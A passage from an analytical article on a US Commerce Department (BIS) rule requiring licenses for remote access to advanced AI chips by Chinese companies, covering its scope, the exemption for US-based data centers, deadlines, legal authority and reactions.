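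BIS requires that the system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, so even one other project on the same chips should end the exemption. The standard is clear, but an operator would have to monitor how the chips are used, or take the customer's word, to apply it. A customer that combines recommendations with a chatbot, as many shopping apps now do, would probably have to run the chatbot on separate chips under the ordinary threshold.

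### Data centers in the United States

The rule's license requirement applies to three kinds of transaction: an export from the United States, a reexport from one foreign country to another, and a transfer within a foreign country. If an American cloud company buys chips for a data center in Virginia and rents them to a Chinese customer there, none of these has taken place. This is true even if the chips were made in Taiwan, since bringing them into the United States is an import. Several law firms describe the rule as covering data centers anywhere in the world. Its text does refer to data centers "wherever located", which would include Virginia if read by itself, but the phrase only describes where the chips are going.

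The rest of the document supports this reading. BIS refers to "overseas data centers" in the summary, and says in the background section that the purpose is to control the use of computing power "located in foreign data centers". Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) also describes the control as applying to operators at non-US data centers. The rule therefore does not require a license for an American data center that rents chips to a Chinese company, whatever the amount.

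The definition of linked data centers has no obvious exclusion for American sites. If a provider pools its machines in Virginia and Japan and offers them to a Chinese customer as one service, BIS could count the Virginia chips when it decides whether the next shipment to Japan needs a license.

Because of this gap, a Chinese company that loses access to chips in Malaysia could try to rent them in Virginia instead. Patel said in ChinaTalk that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds, though he didn't say how much of that computing took place in the United States. Some advocates of monitored access in 2023 would have welcomed rentals in the United States, but the rule requiring cloud providers to check and report such customers is still only a proposal. The restrictions on support for military intelligence and weapons still apply to American providers, but they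 depend on what a provider knows about a customer's work.

### Five countries and two deadlines

The rule also requires a license for almost any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers buyers there more likely than normal to divert chips to China. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can still receive chips without this license if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Amazon could therefore expand a site in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor, but it would still need a license to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies there.

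The rules are less strict for the United Arab Emirates. Most shipments there need a license, but BIS will approve applications by default, and companies on an approved list don't need one.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that the operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. BIS has not explained what happens if an application is still pending on that date, so an operator in that position will have to decide whether to keep serving a large Chinese customer while it waits. Operators that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which seems to mean trouble getting more chips.

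Comments are due within 60 days of publication. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the deadline as 18 January 2027, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January. The 60th day, 18 January, is a federal holiday, which probably explains the difference.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS based the rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. Chips are goods, and American export controls still apply to them after they leave the country. BIS has long restricted what buyers may do with American goods abroad, and it calls the new control a "logical extension" of these restrictions.

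WilmerHale doubts that this is enough. If renting out computing power is a service outside the regulations, as BIS used to advise, a Japanese company that rents existing chips to a new customer isn't exporting or transferring anything. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests it thought it needed a new law, though agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

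BIS has a strong case for requiring a license to ship new chips to a data center that will serve Chinese customers, because there is an export and BIS may consider what will happen to the goods. Its case for regulating a later change of customers is weaker, because it depends on calling that change a transfer. Its case is weakest for requiring existing data centers to get a license for services they already provide, since their chips have neither moved nor changed use. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a license would lift.

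A court may never decide whether the rule exceeds BIS's powers. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its judicial review provisions, so opponents can't use the arguments that states are using against FinCEN in the ownership case. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, for example after a fine. But data center operators need new chips every few years, and BIS clearly has the power to refuse licenses for them or to put an operator on the Entity List, so many foreign operators will probably comply even if their lawyers think the rule goes too far.

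Since 2023, suppliers have needed a license to ship chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that this requirement always covered shipments to someone else's data center if a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the data center's computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

Suppose the Japanese data center had opened in 2024 with 2,000 H100s and the Shanghai company had used 1,200 of them, or 60 percent, from the start. On BIS's reading, the original shipment needed a license. If the company had used 800, or 40 percent, the older rule would not have applied, though the new one would. The older rule also has no minimum size, so a site with 100 chips could need a license if a Chinese company used 60 of them, even though this is less than a tenth of the new threshold.

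National Law Review compares BIS's claim to a conjuring trick, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable". The criticism is fair. The words "for an entity" can mean what BIS says they mean, but companies had good reason to read them differently while BIS was advising that its rules did not cover computing services. But National Law Review overstates BIS's claim when it describes the agency as treating all cloud services to China as violations since 2023. The claim covers only data centers where a Chinese company bought the chips or used most of the computing power.

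### Reactions in Washington and abroad

On the day of the rule's release, Republican John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called it an important step toward keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). He didn't mention that Chinese companies could still rent chips inside the United States.

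Law firms advised clients to start checking customers at once and to comment to BIS on the low threshold, the treatment of linked sites and the unclear licensing deadline. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) described the lack of a ban on American chips in allied countries as good news for data centers there. Operators in those countries still have to find out who owns their customers, and their lenders have to consider the risk of losing a large Chinese tenant. A separate part of the rule, on chip manufacturing, affects Israel. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers can't qualify for the "authorized" status that lets factories ship their advanced chips without a license, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption.

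BIS also warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a lower status in the American export system. In the week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures would help officials find data centers with many more chips than their declared customers need, though they would not identify the customers themselves.
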